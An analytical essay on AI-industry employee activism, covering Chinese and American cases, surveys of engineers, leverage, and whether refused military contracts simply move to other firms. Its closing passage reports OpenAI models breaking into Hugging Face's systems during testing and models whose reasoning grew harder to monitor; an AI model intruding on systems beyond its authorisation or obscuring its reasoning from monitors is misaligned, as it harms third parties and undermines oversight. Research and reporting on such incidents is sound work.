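On 4 July 2025, an anonymous GitHub account called HonestAGI posted an analysis claiming that a version of Huawei's Pangu model closely resembled Alibaba's Qwen. According to The Decoder, the similarities were especially strong in the parameters that control how a model weighs different parts of a text. Huawei's AI laboratory replied the next day that it had developed and trained the model independently (The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025)).

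Inside Telecom's *Huawei Asserts AI Models' Domestic Following Whistleblower* reports that another anonymous author, who claimed to work at Huawei, then alleged on GitHub that the company's teams had used outside models to catch up with rivals. This was closer to whistleblowing than to activism. Anonymity protected the author but made the claim harder to believe, because readers could not check whether the author had worked on the model.

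In 2026 the main dispute was about AI replacing workers. A program called "colleague skill" went viral because it could turn a person's chat logs and documents into an AI agent that imitated their work. Within a week Deng Xiaoxian, a developer with a legal background, released a counter-tool for employees whose managers told them to write down what they knew for AI training. It replaces the important parts of what they write with "correct but useless nonsense" and keeps the real version for the employee. Global Neighbours reports that it attracted more than 4 million views in four days, though the view count is weak evidence of how many people used the tool at work. Deng said she opposed the malicious use of AI, not AI itself, according to the same report.

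Meta's employees petitioned openly over a similar grievance that spring. Users of Deng's tool hide their objection from their managers, so they are closer to saboteurs than to conscientious refusers. Hiding makes sense where open organising is dangerous, but it can't persuade managers to change a policy if they don't know anyone objects.

Public discussion of workers' fear of replacement was allowed. *Labor pains and AI gains not the only option* (Liu, 2026) addressed it in China Daily, a state newspaper. Courts have also sided with some of those who lost their jobs. A financial technology company in Hangzhou tried to move an employee to a much lower-paid post because AI could do his job, and then dismissed him. The court ordered the company to pay more than 260,000 yuan, about $38,000, according to *Chinese Court Sets Limits on AI-Driven Firings* (Jungco, 2026).

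A Beijing arbitration panel reached a similar result for a man who had collected map data by hand since 2009. Chinese law lets employers end a contract when a major change in circumstances makes it impossible to perform. NPR's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026) reported that the panel considered the switch to AI the company's own business choice rather than such a change. These decisions help protect individuals from dismissal but give staff no say in whether a company adopts AI or what kind it builds.

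The Chinese government has made it harder for leading AI researchers to leave the country. Since early 2026, some of the top AI staff at Alibaba, DeepSeek and other private companies have needed official approval to travel abroad. In September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some executives now needed it too, even for short trips. The limits are not a complete ban, and it is unclear how many families they cover (黃, *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令 嚴防AI技術外流*, 2026). New rules that took effect on 15 September also let officials stop people from leaving if they break technology export rules and endanger industrial or technological security. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that such offences "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted" (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

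The government says the travel limits are meant to stop technology and expertise from leaking abroad, and there is no evidence that it designed them to suppress dissent. But they may have that effect, because a researcher who needs permission to travel cannot easily threaten to join a foreign lab. Researchers can still move to a Chinese competitor, but that does not help those who object to government policy.

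### Military and surveillance work

There is no well-known collective protest by Chinese technology staff against military or surveillance work, although Chinese companies have supplied surveillance systems that police used against Uyghurs in Xinjiang. In December 2020, Huawei's communications chief in Denmark resigned in protest after reports that the company had tested face-recognition software that could alert police to Uyghurs. Huawei said it was only a test.

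The lack of reported protests is weak evidence that Chinese staff do not object. Most cases at Google became public through leaks. A Chinese employee who leaked a military contract could face prosecution for revealing state secrets, and domestic newspapers could not freely publish the story. Outside monitoring also declined when China Labour Bulletin, a Hong Kong group that had tracked strikes for three decades, closed in 2025. Researchers who search only in English, as Nedzhvetskaya and Tan did, would miss much of the remaining coverage.

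Still, the lack of reported protests against military work is some evidence that no large ones took place. The Alibaba case and 996.ICU became public despite censorship, so a petition against military work with thousands of signatures might well have leaked too. Small refusals, transfer requests and quiet resignations would be almost impossible to detect. Some Chinese engineers probably also support their country's military, as many American engineers support theirs.

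### Does restraint by Western staff help China?

American officials often cite China when they oppose slowing AI down. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said that a moratorium would cost the country its competitive edge, according to Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. Applied to employee activism, the argument has four premises:

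1. Protest by Western staff reduces what Western companies build or what their governments can use.
2. Chinese staff cannot restrain their own companies in the same way.
3. China would therefore gain on the West in AI.
4. That gain would do more harm than the work the protesters want to stop.

The first premise is doubtful for most protests against contracts, because another American supplier usually takes over the work. Critics who call protest pointless for this reason cannot also say that it gives China a large advantage, unless the replacement is much worse or slower. The premise is more plausible for an industry-wide demand, such as slowing the development of frontier models.

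In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) answers that version of the argument. Parrack estimates that the US has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and considers this more important than a research lead of a few months. If China put half its computing power into research, the US could put in twice as much by using only a ninth of its own. Parrack also argues that slower development would give American labs time to guard against theft, which could otherwise let China copy much of their lead overnight, and that it might prevent accidents that would cause delays anyway.

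This reply is persuasive as long as the computing advantage lasts and Americans can use it. Parrack acknowledges that export controls might fail and that China might pool its computing power while American companies keep theirs separate. The analysis also concerns a government-managed slowdown. A sudden strike at one lab would not give the US the same control over the pace.

*Pacing the Frontier* avoids part of the problem by calling for an international effort. It acknowledges that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. But its signers had no comparable movement in China to work with. Of the first 1,134 signers, 1,116 worked for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta. Chinese researchers had little reason to sign a request to the US government, and doing so might have been risky.

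Chinese AI companies face little pressure from their staff, particularly over military work, but the government could order them to slow down. Some of their leaders are also worried about safety. Peng Zhang, the chief executive of the Chinese developer Z.ai, signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be built safely and the public supports it. Future of Life Institute (2025) found no signatures from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, although some of their staff had signed.

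People in China have used the same argument about catching up. In remarks published by Lausan, one of the spreadsheet's creators said that China, as a developing country, "could only count on 996 to catch up", and that long hours had helped Huawei overtake a foreign competitor. If each side accepts harmful practices because the other might get ahead, neither has a reason to stop. That is a good argument for an agreement between them, but not for assuming that if one side stopped, the other would follow.

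Whether the fourth premise holds depends on what the staff are asking for. A ban on using AI for mass surveillance of Americans would give China's armed forces no obvious benefit, so competition with China is a poor reason to reject it. Limits on autonomous weapons might be a greater disadvantage if China fielded reliable ones first, and employees who want such limits have to consider that possibility. The argument is strongest against refusing defensive work that no other supplier can do well, but very few of the protests at American companies since 2018 fit that description.

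## What gives employees leverage, and how it has changed since 2018

Chinese technology staff have little leverage over military contracts, partly because they can be jailed for organising openly. American and British staff are much freer to organise, but their results vary widely. OpenAI's employees got their chief executive back within days in 2023, but in 2026 Google signed its classified Pentagon agreement on the day hundreds of its employees published a letter opposing it.

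Leverage is the cost that staff can credibly impose on an employer that ignores them. It depends on:

- how many of them would act, and how far they would go;
- how much it would cost to replace them;
- whether they can coordinate;
- how exposed the employer is to bad publicity, lost customers and official scrutiny.

Managers weigh this cost against what they would lose by giving way. Suppose 100 engineers threaten to resign over a contract, and replacing each would cost $200,000 in recruitment and delayed work. Losing them all would cost the company $20 million, which is more than the $9 million Google told staff Maven was worth, but far less than the $250 million a year it reportedly hoped to earn later. If managers expect only ten to leave, the likely loss falls to $2 million, and even the $9 million contract is worth keeping.

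An employee who is hard to replace needs less support from colleagues to have leverage. For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues asked software engineers what happened when they had ethical concerns about their work. One engineer who resigned thought the project would probably never go live, because nobody else on it could write software well. Another turned down a contract, and the company hired someone else.

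A company's exposure to customer anger depends on who it sells to. When OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon, many angry customers deleted ChatGPT, which took only seconds. A company that sells mainly to governments has few such customers to lose.

### Why people wait for their colleagues

Most employees would feel safer signing a petition with a thousand signers than one with five. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of such decisions in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will.

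On a team of ten, each person might sign a petition only after a certain number of colleagues have signed, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The person with a threshold of 0 signs first, which prompts the person with a threshold of 1, and so on until all ten have signed. If the second person's threshold were 2 instead, the petition would stop at one signature, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two. Managers would see unanimous dissent in the first case and a single dissenter in the second, even though the team's views are almost the same in both.

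A short list of signatures is therefore weak evidence that most staff are content. Some may not have signed because they didn't know about the petition. Word of the Maven letter spread quickly on Google's internal forums, but in 2026 a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that some colleagues had not heard of the letter against the classified agreement.

Organisers can make people more willing to sign a letter by letting them sign anonymously. But unless someone verifies the signatures, managers can dismiss an anonymous list as the work of outsiders or of a few people signing repeatedly. "We Will Not Be Divided", the joint letter from Google and OpenAI staff, avoided this problem because its organisers verified every signer. Engadget reported that when the letter had just over 450 signatures, about half the signers had chosen to be named.

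Even a small reduction in risk can revive a stalled petition. Suppose that, with anonymity, everyone on the cautious team except the first signer needs one fewer colleague to sign before they do. The team's thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 become 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. Two people join once the first has signed, and the rest then follow.

Anonymity also has drawbacks, however. Signers have to trust the organisers to keep the list secret, and a respected researcher's name may persuade colleagues more than the number of signatures does. Managers can also learn little from an anonymous signature about whether the signer would resign. Paoli (2025) reported in *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter warning the company's AI* that the signers, all unnamed, expected the company's AI to do great damage to democracy, jobs and the planet. Amazon could see from the list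 that many people were unhappy, but not whether it risked losing anyone it badly needed.

### What staff say they would do

Surveys are the most direct evidence of how many people would act, though most are now old. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) surveyed machine-learning researchers just over a year after Google decided to leave Maven. *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) surveyed people with AI skills at American companies for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University.

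The research organisation RAND then used Pentagon funding to survey software engineers. Ryseff's recruitment plan for the survey, in *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence*, cited the recent rise in employee activism. In the newest of these surveys, *A New Digital Divide*, Miklian and Hoelscher (2025) studied how Silicon Valley developers see their influence on democracy.

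| Survey | Who answered, and when | Response rate | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 524 authors of papers at two leading conferences, September to October 2019 | 17% | Do you support or oppose researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons? | 58% strongly opposed |
| Aiken and colleagues | 160 AI professionals in six US cities, March to May 2020 | 4% | Do you feel negative, neutral or positive about working on a Pentagon-funded AI project? | 38% positive, nearly 40% neutral, under 25% negative |
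| RAND | 1,178 software engineers, December 2020 to April 2021 | 1.1% | How comfortable are you with various military uses of AI? | 71% uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised |
| Widder and colleagues | 115 volunteers, mostly software engineers, May to August 2022 | None, as anyone could take part | Have you ever had ethical concerns about software you were asked to work on? | Military uses were the most common concern (17 people) |
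| Miklian and Hoelscher | 421 developers in the San Francisco Bay Area, mid-2024 | Not given | What would you do under pressure to restrict people's freedoms, for example by building a feature that could help to surveil citizens? | 74% would build it; 26% would refuse or escalate |

Opposition to military work depends heavily on what the work is. Among Zhang's respondents, 58% strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20% for surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 6% for military logistics. In an experiment, Aiken and colleagues showed each respondent one of five imaginary Pentagon contracts. 86% of those shown a project to predict extreme weather for American disaster relief would work on it, but only 42% would work on augmented-reality headsets to make American soldiers more effective, a project much like Microsoft's HoloLens contract. However, only about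 20 people read each description, so the 42% were eight people.

RAND's respondents were similarly comfortable with non-battlefield uses. Staff at large software companies were more divided about lethal uses, and at three such companies at least a third were uncomfortable with them, according to ExecutiveGov (2022). A campaign against autonomous weapons can therefore expect much wider support than one against having the Pentagon as a customer. This is a problem for opponents of "any lawful use" contracts, which cover logistics as well as weapons.

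People are also less likely to act than to object. Of all Zhang's respondents, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. Only about a dozen people are known to have resigned from Google over Maven. The comparison is inexact because Maven's software left decisions to people, and threatening to resign is much easier than resigning. Zhang's respondents were also more likely than nonrespondents to be academics, and a university is unlikely to build such weapons, so many of them were unlikely to have to follow through.

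When Aiken and colleagues asked people what they would do if their employer bid for one of the imaginary contracts, public protest, resignation and speaking out publicly were the least popular answers. Objectors mostly said they would avoid the project or raise concerns with a superior. Across all the contracts, 36% said they would ask to work on the project. This makes objectors easier to replace, since managers may find volunteers among other staff. Staff also cannot refuse work for a customer they don't know about, and only 17% said they always knew who was funding their projects.

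Some participants in *It's about power* said they had not acted because they had families to support or feared bad references. One pointed out that colleagues on H-1B visas, which tie the right to stay in the United States to a job, have to find a new employer quickly if they leave. Savings, supportive parents and, in one case, a father's life insurance had made it easier for others to act. An interviewee thought managers took ultimatums more seriously when they came from a large group. The survey cannot show how common these experiences are, because participants volunteered and the researchers were looking for people with ethical concerns.

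Low response rates make the other results uncertain too. RAND told invitees that the Pentagon's AI centre was paying for the study, which may have put off its strongest critics or attracted people who wanted to complain. CSET removed references to national defence from some invitations and found no clear difference in how many people replied, but this does not show that those who replied had typical views. The basic figures are also inconsistent, since CSET's *DOD and the U.S. tech sector relationship* later gave CSET's own survey 164 responses and a response rate of 1.4%. That comparison also treats stated willingness to work on a project as a measure of behaviour, though it is only what people say.

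Fewer surveys ask researchers about the risks of AI itself. In 2019, 68% of Zhang's respondents wanted the field to give AI safety a higher priority, compared with 47% in a similar 2016 survey, though the two surveys defined safety differently. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the question's wording, saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

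None of these surveys sampled the staff of the frontier labs as a group, and all of them predate the Pentagon disputes of 2026. A DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that American colleagues worry more about existential risk than about military contracts. This is one person's impression, but if it is right, a campaign about the pace of AI development could attract people who would not sign a letter about weapons.

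### Layoffs and costlier concessions

Software engineers were scarce when Google's staff protested against Maven, and they remained so for several years. As late as May 2022, Widder told engineers whose concerns went unanswered, in *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it, its how you use it*, that they could find another job with little or no gap in employment or loss of pay. One engineer interviewed for *It's about power* recalled that every developer he knew still had work after the 2008 crash. He thought this gave developers a duty to be stubborn about ethics.

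Since then, the largest technology companies have laid off tens of thousands of people. Google cut about 12,000 jobs in January 2023, and some employees found out when their badges stopped working. Meta cut about 8,000 on 20 May 2026, according to the Alphabet Workers Union (2026). In IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), Andrew Duca, the founder of a tax software company, said that people were now more afraid of not finding another job. AI models also write most of the code at the leading labs. Laura Nolan, the engineer who resigned over Maven, told *Fortune* that companies want to move money into AI and think it may even replace engineers.

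A threat to resign works only if the employer wants the person to stay. Google has offered voluntary exit packages to more than 70,000 employees, according to the union, and a company that pays people to leave has less reason to fear resignations. The union counts the packages as a victory because it had asked for voluntary buyouts before any compulsory layoffs. The packages may well have spared some people a layoff, but they also suit a company that wants to cut costs, so it is hard to tell how much Google conceded under pressure.

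Giving way to staff has also become riskier for companies. Google could drop Maven in 2018 without endangering the rest of its business. By 2026 it had more Pentagon business to lose, and the government had just punished Anthropic for refusing "any lawful use" terms that several competitors had accepted. Employees therefore needed more leverage to get the same result, and they had to organise without many of the internal forums that had helped them in 2018.

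### Signatures as a share of staff

By mid-May 2018, about 4,000 of Google's roughly 85,000 employees (4.7%) had signed the Maven letter. Google had about 187,000 employees in February 2026, according to Lee (2026). About 600 of them (0.3%) signed that April's letter against classified military work, and by early May it had about 1,000 signatures (0.5%). It would have needed almost 8,800 signatures to match the Maven letter's share.

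This comparison exaggerates the decline somewhat, because the Maven letter had been circulating for much longer when it reached 4,000 signatures. Company-wide percentages also hide differences between parts of the company. In 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter against military contracts. They were about 5% of the lab, according to *Time*, which is slightly more than the percentage of Google employees who signed the Maven letter. The percentages also don't show how senior the signers were.

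Still, the decline is probably real. By May 2026, more than 4,000 Google employees had signed a petition for better job security, four times as many as had signed the letter against classified work. The petition's signers had a personal stake in the result, and American law protects such a petition much more clearly than it protects the letter. Yet after more than a year of campaigning, they made up only about 2% of the workforce.

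### A few researchers who are hard to replace

Laura Nolan thinks technology workers have less influence than they once did, mainly because of layoffs and cost-cutting. She adds that they never organised effectively, because companies treated them well. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to *Fortune* in May hoped to use "the little leverage that exists" to win more openness about military contracts.

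DeepMind's union organisers are much more confident about their position. They told Steinhorn that the lab's researchers are scarce, that its personnel department worries a great deal about losing them, and that DeepMind had not laid anyone off in years. They also think the technology changes so fast that a model could be out of date before a new employee had learned to work on it. Union supporters have a reason to sound confident before a ballot, but the labs' spending on researchers suggests that they are right about scarcity.

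In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief replied that only a few people in senior roles could expect offers that large. Even if Altman was exaggerating, companies compete this hard only for people who are difficult to replace.

High pay also makes it harder to leave. Technology companies give employees much of their pay in shares that they receive gradually, often over four years. Someone granted $8 million in shares who resigns after one year may give up $6 million. Duca told IT Brew that most developers are in "golden handcuffs" and that people on seven-figure pay will overlook a lot. A researcher's pay indicates how much the employer would lose if she left, but high pay also gives managers a reason to doubt that she will leave.

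An employee's threat to quit is more credible when a competitor wants to hire her, because the competitor may replace the shares she gives up. But a researcher who objects to the Pentagon's terms has few other frontier labs to choose from, since OpenAI and xAI have also accepted them. Anthropic is the main exception, though it still wants to supply the military within limits it has set. Leaving the frontier labs would be a much greater sacrifice.

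Nolan and the organisers can both be right, because they are mostly describing different people. The Maven protest relied on large numbers of general software engineers, who could reach colleagues quickly and find other jobs easily. Engineers in similar jobs today are easier to replace and find it harder to organise. Over the same period, a small number of researchers have become more valuable, and they could do serious damage without thousands of signatures. If thirty people who understood how to train the next version of Gemini stopped work together, the delay could cost Google more than the resignation of several hundred engineers in other departments.

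So far the researchers have gained little from their advantage. Alex Turner, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori have all left DeepMind since Google signed its classified agreement, but the contract is unchanged. Management seems to have become more cautious. Employees told Steinhorn that it had been "timid" about opposing the union since Liguori's revelations. But its concession over the lifetime ban on criticism is much smaller than giving up a Pentagon contract would be.

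When researchers leave one at a time, managers also have time to replace each of them. Leaving or striking together would disrupt the lab much more, but no group of researchers at a frontier lab has yet tried a strike over military work. Even a small group may struggle to agree, because some researchers support the contracts and others care more about different risks. The same DeepMind employee described Anthropic's staff as unusually devoted to Dario Amodei and the company's mission, but said some were becoming interested in organising too, particularly over corporate governance that would centralise power.

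AI researchers may not stay scarce. If AI comes to do most of the research, the labs will depend on far fewer people, and staff will lose much of their power to check their employers.

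## Whether protest changes outcomes or moves the work to other firms

Staff with enough leverage to make their employer give up a contract may still not stop the work. The customer can often take it to another supplier, which is displacement. Reports of a successful protest usually mean only that the employer changed its mind, but a protest can affect four different things:

- what the employer decides, such as whether to renew a contract;
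- whether anybody does the work;
- the terms, quality or timing of the work;
- what other companies, and the same company's later managers, consider acceptable.

### A simple estimate and what it leaves out

The expected share of the work that a protest prevents is the chance that it makes the employer withdraw, multiplied by the share of the work that nobody else would take over. In a hypothetical case with a 20% chance of withdrawal and 10% of the work left undone, the protest would prevent an expected 2% of the work. Better organising would not help much in this case, because even a protest that was certain to succeed would prevent only 10%.

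This estimate leaves out delay, which matters if the customer needs the work soon, and cost, since a customer with fewer suppliers to choose from may have to pay more. A withdrawal can also set a precedent that encourages staff elsewhere or leads customers to prepare for the next refusal.

The most awkward omission is that some suppliers are more careful than others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a project would lead to 100 harmful uses without safeguards. The present supplier's safeguards would stop 30% of them, leaving 70. If that supplier withdraws, 10% of the work disappears, which reduces the 100 potential harmful uses to 90. But the new supplier's safeguards stop only 10% of those, leaving 81. The protest would then reduce the work but increase the harm. If the new supplier were as careful as the old one, the number of harmful uses would fall to 63.

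### Maven after Google

Palantir, a data-analysis company, became Project Maven's main industry partner soon after Google withdrew, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Any delay was probably short, because Google had agreed to keep working until March 2019, which gave the Pentagon nine months to find a replacement.

Maven is now far larger than the $9 million contract that Google gave up. In May 2024 the Pentagon awarded Palantir up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, a software platform that grew out of the project. A year later it raised the limit to $1.275 billion, according to the contract record on HigherGov, a commercial database of federal contracts. By September 2025 the Pentagon had committed only about $300 million.

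*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the platform had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun. A Pentagon official told a conference that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Users can select a target that AI has detected, compare the available weapons and order the strike in one program. The Google employees who signed the 2018 letter correctly warned that the military could use the technology this way, but their protest did not prevent it.

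Not all of this growth replaced work Google would have done. Google supplied image recognition for a trial, whereas Palantir's platform combines many kinds of intelligence and has also used language models since 2024.

Maven also moved to a company that is harder to embarrass because, as Belfield points out, Palantir relies on large clients. Palantir was the only bidder for the 2024 contract, so the Pentagon may have paid more than it would have if Google had competed. But the contract followed a prototype Palantir had already built, so the lack of other bids is weak evidence that Google's departure raised the price.

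### The JEDI cloud and the Army headset

The Pentagon still had other bidders after Google withdrew from the JEDI competition. Microsoft won the contract in October 2019, and Amazon challenged the award in court. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in July 2021, then split its successor, worth up to $9 billion, among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in December 2022. The military got its large cloud contract about three years late, much more because of Amazon's lawsuit than because of Google's staff. Google had objected to having a single supplier and wanted a share of the work, which it eventually got.

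The Army headset case shows how easily a protest could get credit for a result it did not cause. In 2019 Microsoft rejected its employees' demand to cancel the contract, and two years later it won a production deal worth up to almost $22 billion. Soldiers who tested the headset complained of headaches, nausea and eyestrain, and Congress cut funding to buy it. In 2025 Microsoft transferred the contract to the weapons company Anduril and stayed on as its cloud supplier.

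Microsoft's employees got most of what they had asked for six years earlier, but the technical problems explain the change much better than their protest does. A list of demands and outcomes might still show it as a late victory. The work also went to a company whose staff are less likely to object, since they chose to work for a weapons maker.

### The Pentagon after Anthropic's refusal

The Pentagon's response to Anthropic in 2026 is the best recent test of whether refused work moves to other firms. Because Anthropic's management made the refusal itself, the test depends only on how far other companies could replace what Anthropic had supplied, and not on how much staff pressure contributed.

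OpenAI agreed within hours to supply classified networks, but replacing Claude took longer. On 27 February Hegseth set a six-month deadline for the handover, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). In mid-March the Pentagon's AI chief said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products then in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). By 10 September about 90% of the classified work had moved, Vincent reported. On 5 October, more than five weeks after Hegseth's deadline, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The military did not have to stop work, because it kept using Claude until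 other models were ready.

It is hard to tell whether the replacements are worse. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok, xAI's model, much faster than both. Palantir's technology chief also said the change had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Both men had reasons to play down any loss. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could produce what took four hours on government systems. But the official's main complaint was that the government's unclassified AI portal did not let staff build agents or connect AI to their email, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models.

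Anthropic lost defence business beyond its own contract. According to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*, an investor said that ten defence start-ups in his firm's portfolio had backed away from Claude for defence work. Popular AI explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026) that the August ruling in Anthropic's favour still left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The courts may therefore protect a company from punishment for refusing, but they will not stop the work from moving to other firms.

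The refusal also reduced the leverage of future refusals. Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake and that the Pentagon would never do so again. It can now choose among OpenAI, Google and xAI, so if one objected to a use of its model, the Pentagon could switch much faster than it did in 2026.

All three of these companies accepted "any lawful use" terms, so the Pentagon replaced a supplier that insisted on two firm limits with others that asked for less. Anthropic could not have stayed as the more scrupulous supplier, because the Pentagon had rejected its terms. By leaving, it gave up only whatever influence it would have had after conceding those limits.

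The dispute did affect the terms of the work. Scientific American reported that OpenAI added its limits on surveillance under pressure from inside and outside the company.

### What the databases can and cannot show

To look beyond the famous cases, Boag, Suresh and colleagues (2022) classified 150 actions on ethical issues, up to 2021, from the Collective Action in Tech archive in *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability*. Of these, 73 were letters and petitions and only 11 were protest strikes. No strike in the archive involved a majority of a company's workers.

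Boag and colleagues found that in 2017 and 2018 some campaigns won with the support of only 1% to 3% of staff, partly because companies feared losing recruits. Companies then learned that they could wait out the bad press if staff did nothing beyond publishing a letter. Boag and colleagues borrow a rule from the union organiser Jane McAlevey that workers need more power to win a concession when the employer has more to lose by granting it. When GitHub employees asked their company to drop its contract with ICE, over 700 outside developers supported them, but GitHub had tens of millions of users and kept the contract.

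Abdalla also found that successes had become rarer. Newspaper reports of worker action at Google and Microsoft peaked in the late 2010s. He attributes the lack of success partly to retaliation and to contract clauses that rule out cancellation under staff pressure. The fall in reported actions may also reflect what editors chose to cover or a change in workers' tactics. Unions take much longer than letters to produce results, and technology workers formed twelve unions in 2021, more than in any earlier year, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why the balance of power in tech is shifting toward workers* (2022).

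Belfield was more hopeful in 2020. He described employees as "veto players" whose agreement the government and company managers both needed before leading American companies would work widely on autonomous weapons. But employees can at most veto their own company's participation. Belfield also wrote that activism had "temporarily paused" the relationship between the US military and technology companies, and the pause did turn out to be temporary.

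None of this research gives a reliable success rate, because the archive and Abdalla's count both depend on news reports, which can miss quiet concessions. A manager who drops a sales pitch after a few engineers complain has no reason to announce it. Suppose managers give way publicly in 10 campaigns out of 100, give way quietly in another 10 and refuse in 80. If the press reports every public concession, a quarter of the refusals and none of the quiet concessions, a researcher will find 10 successes in 30 campaigns. The apparent success rate is 33%, but the true rate is 20%. If quiet concessions were much more common, the apparent rate could instead be lower than the true one.

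The effect of staff pressure is also hard to separate from that of the press and outside campaigners, as with Maven and Amazon's face recognition. Boag and colleagues acknowledge that the archive records individual actions, so it cannot show how much each one contributed to a campaign's result.

In December 2016, 2,843 technology workers pledged not to help build databases that would target people by religion or national origin, a pledge that has been cited as an industry-wide success. Donald Trump had said during his campaign that he would track Muslims in this way. Before the pledge, Twitter was the only large technology company that had publicly refused to help with a Muslim registry. Facebook, Apple, Google, Microsoft and others then refused too, and the new administration did not build one. The order of events suggests that the pledge influenced the companies. It is much weaker evidence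 that the pledge stopped the registry, because the administration might have abandoned the idea anyway.

Management researchers have better data on protests outside AI. Brayden King (2008) studied boycotts of American companies from 1990 to 2005 and found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott attracted heavy press coverage and when their sales or reputation had already suffered. This finding fits OpenAI's quick amendment in March 2026, when customers were deleting its app.

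Forrest Briscoe and Sean Safford (2008) found that health benefits for employees' same-sex partners spread more widely among large American companies once companies known for resisting activists had adopted them. If the same is true of military AI, Google's concession in 2018 was unlikely to change the industry, because other companies could dismiss it as typical of Google. Google's weapons pledge lasted almost seven years, but Amazon and Microsoft competed for military work throughout.

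### Is protest futile or harmful?

The strongest argument against protest is that the Pentagon has a huge budget and several willing suppliers, so if staff persuade one company to leave, another takes the contract. The companies most likely to leave are those whose employees care most about misuse, so the work tends to move to companies where fewer people will object. Customers can also protect themselves against refusals, as the Pentagon has done by using several models and Israel has done through the terms of the Nimbus contract. Protesters may lose their jobs and leave the people they wanted to protect no safer, or worse off.

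The cases since 2018 support much of this argument. No withdrawal by a single American supplier is known to have ended a major military AI programme.

The best reply is that whether the work moves elsewhere depends on the other suppliers, and staff can influence them too. Suppose four companies could do a job and one refuses. If each of the other three has an independent 10% chance of refusing, the chance that nobody does the work is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If each has a 50% chance, it is one in eight. One company's refusal can therefore matter much more when the others are likely to refuse too. In practice the chances are not independent. The companies that rejected a Muslim registry made it easier for others to reject it, while the government's punishment of Anthropic gave its competitors a reason to sign.

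A joint refusal by the best-known companies is not enough to keep a technology from a customer if others can provide an adequate product. Once IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had all stopped selling face recognition to American police, none of them could expect to lose the business to either of the others. But police could still buy the technology from specialist suppliers such as NEC. A joint refusal has a better chance of working with frontier models, because very few companies can build them.

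The futility argument is also much weaker when staff want better terms than when they want their employer to give up the contract. If a company keeps the contract and accepts a limit, no work moves to a less careful competitor. The customer may still drop the company, as the Pentagon dropped Anthropic, and it can now do so more easily. Staff at one lab are therefore unlikely to win strict limits unless staff at its competitors are demanding the same ones.

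## Collective action by staff as a means to AI safety

Most staff campaigns have concerned customers and contracts. Some researchers and writers hope that the same methods could also reduce the risk that advanced AI escapes human control or does catastrophic damage. Their argument has five premises:

1. Staff learn of dangers before outsiders do.
2. The labs cannot make progress without them.
3. Enough of them are worried to act.
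4. They can act together before it is too late.
5. Their action would slow or correct the labs, and not merely hand the lead to a less careful one.

All five have to be true at the same time, which is a demanding requirement. Evidence of danger is likely to be most convincing when AI is most capable, but by then the labs may need their staff least.

### What staff know and how many are worried

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that labs know a great deal about their models' risks that the public does not, and have only weak obligations to share it. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in 2026 likewise wrote that safety staff "see risks before anyone else". They had good reason to say so, since one of them, Korbak, had investigated why some OpenAI models'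 reasoning had become harder to monitor.

But staff can miss what their own models are doing. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the activity to its own testing, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Staff are therefore a better source on what unreleased models can do and what managers plan to do with them than on incidents like this one.

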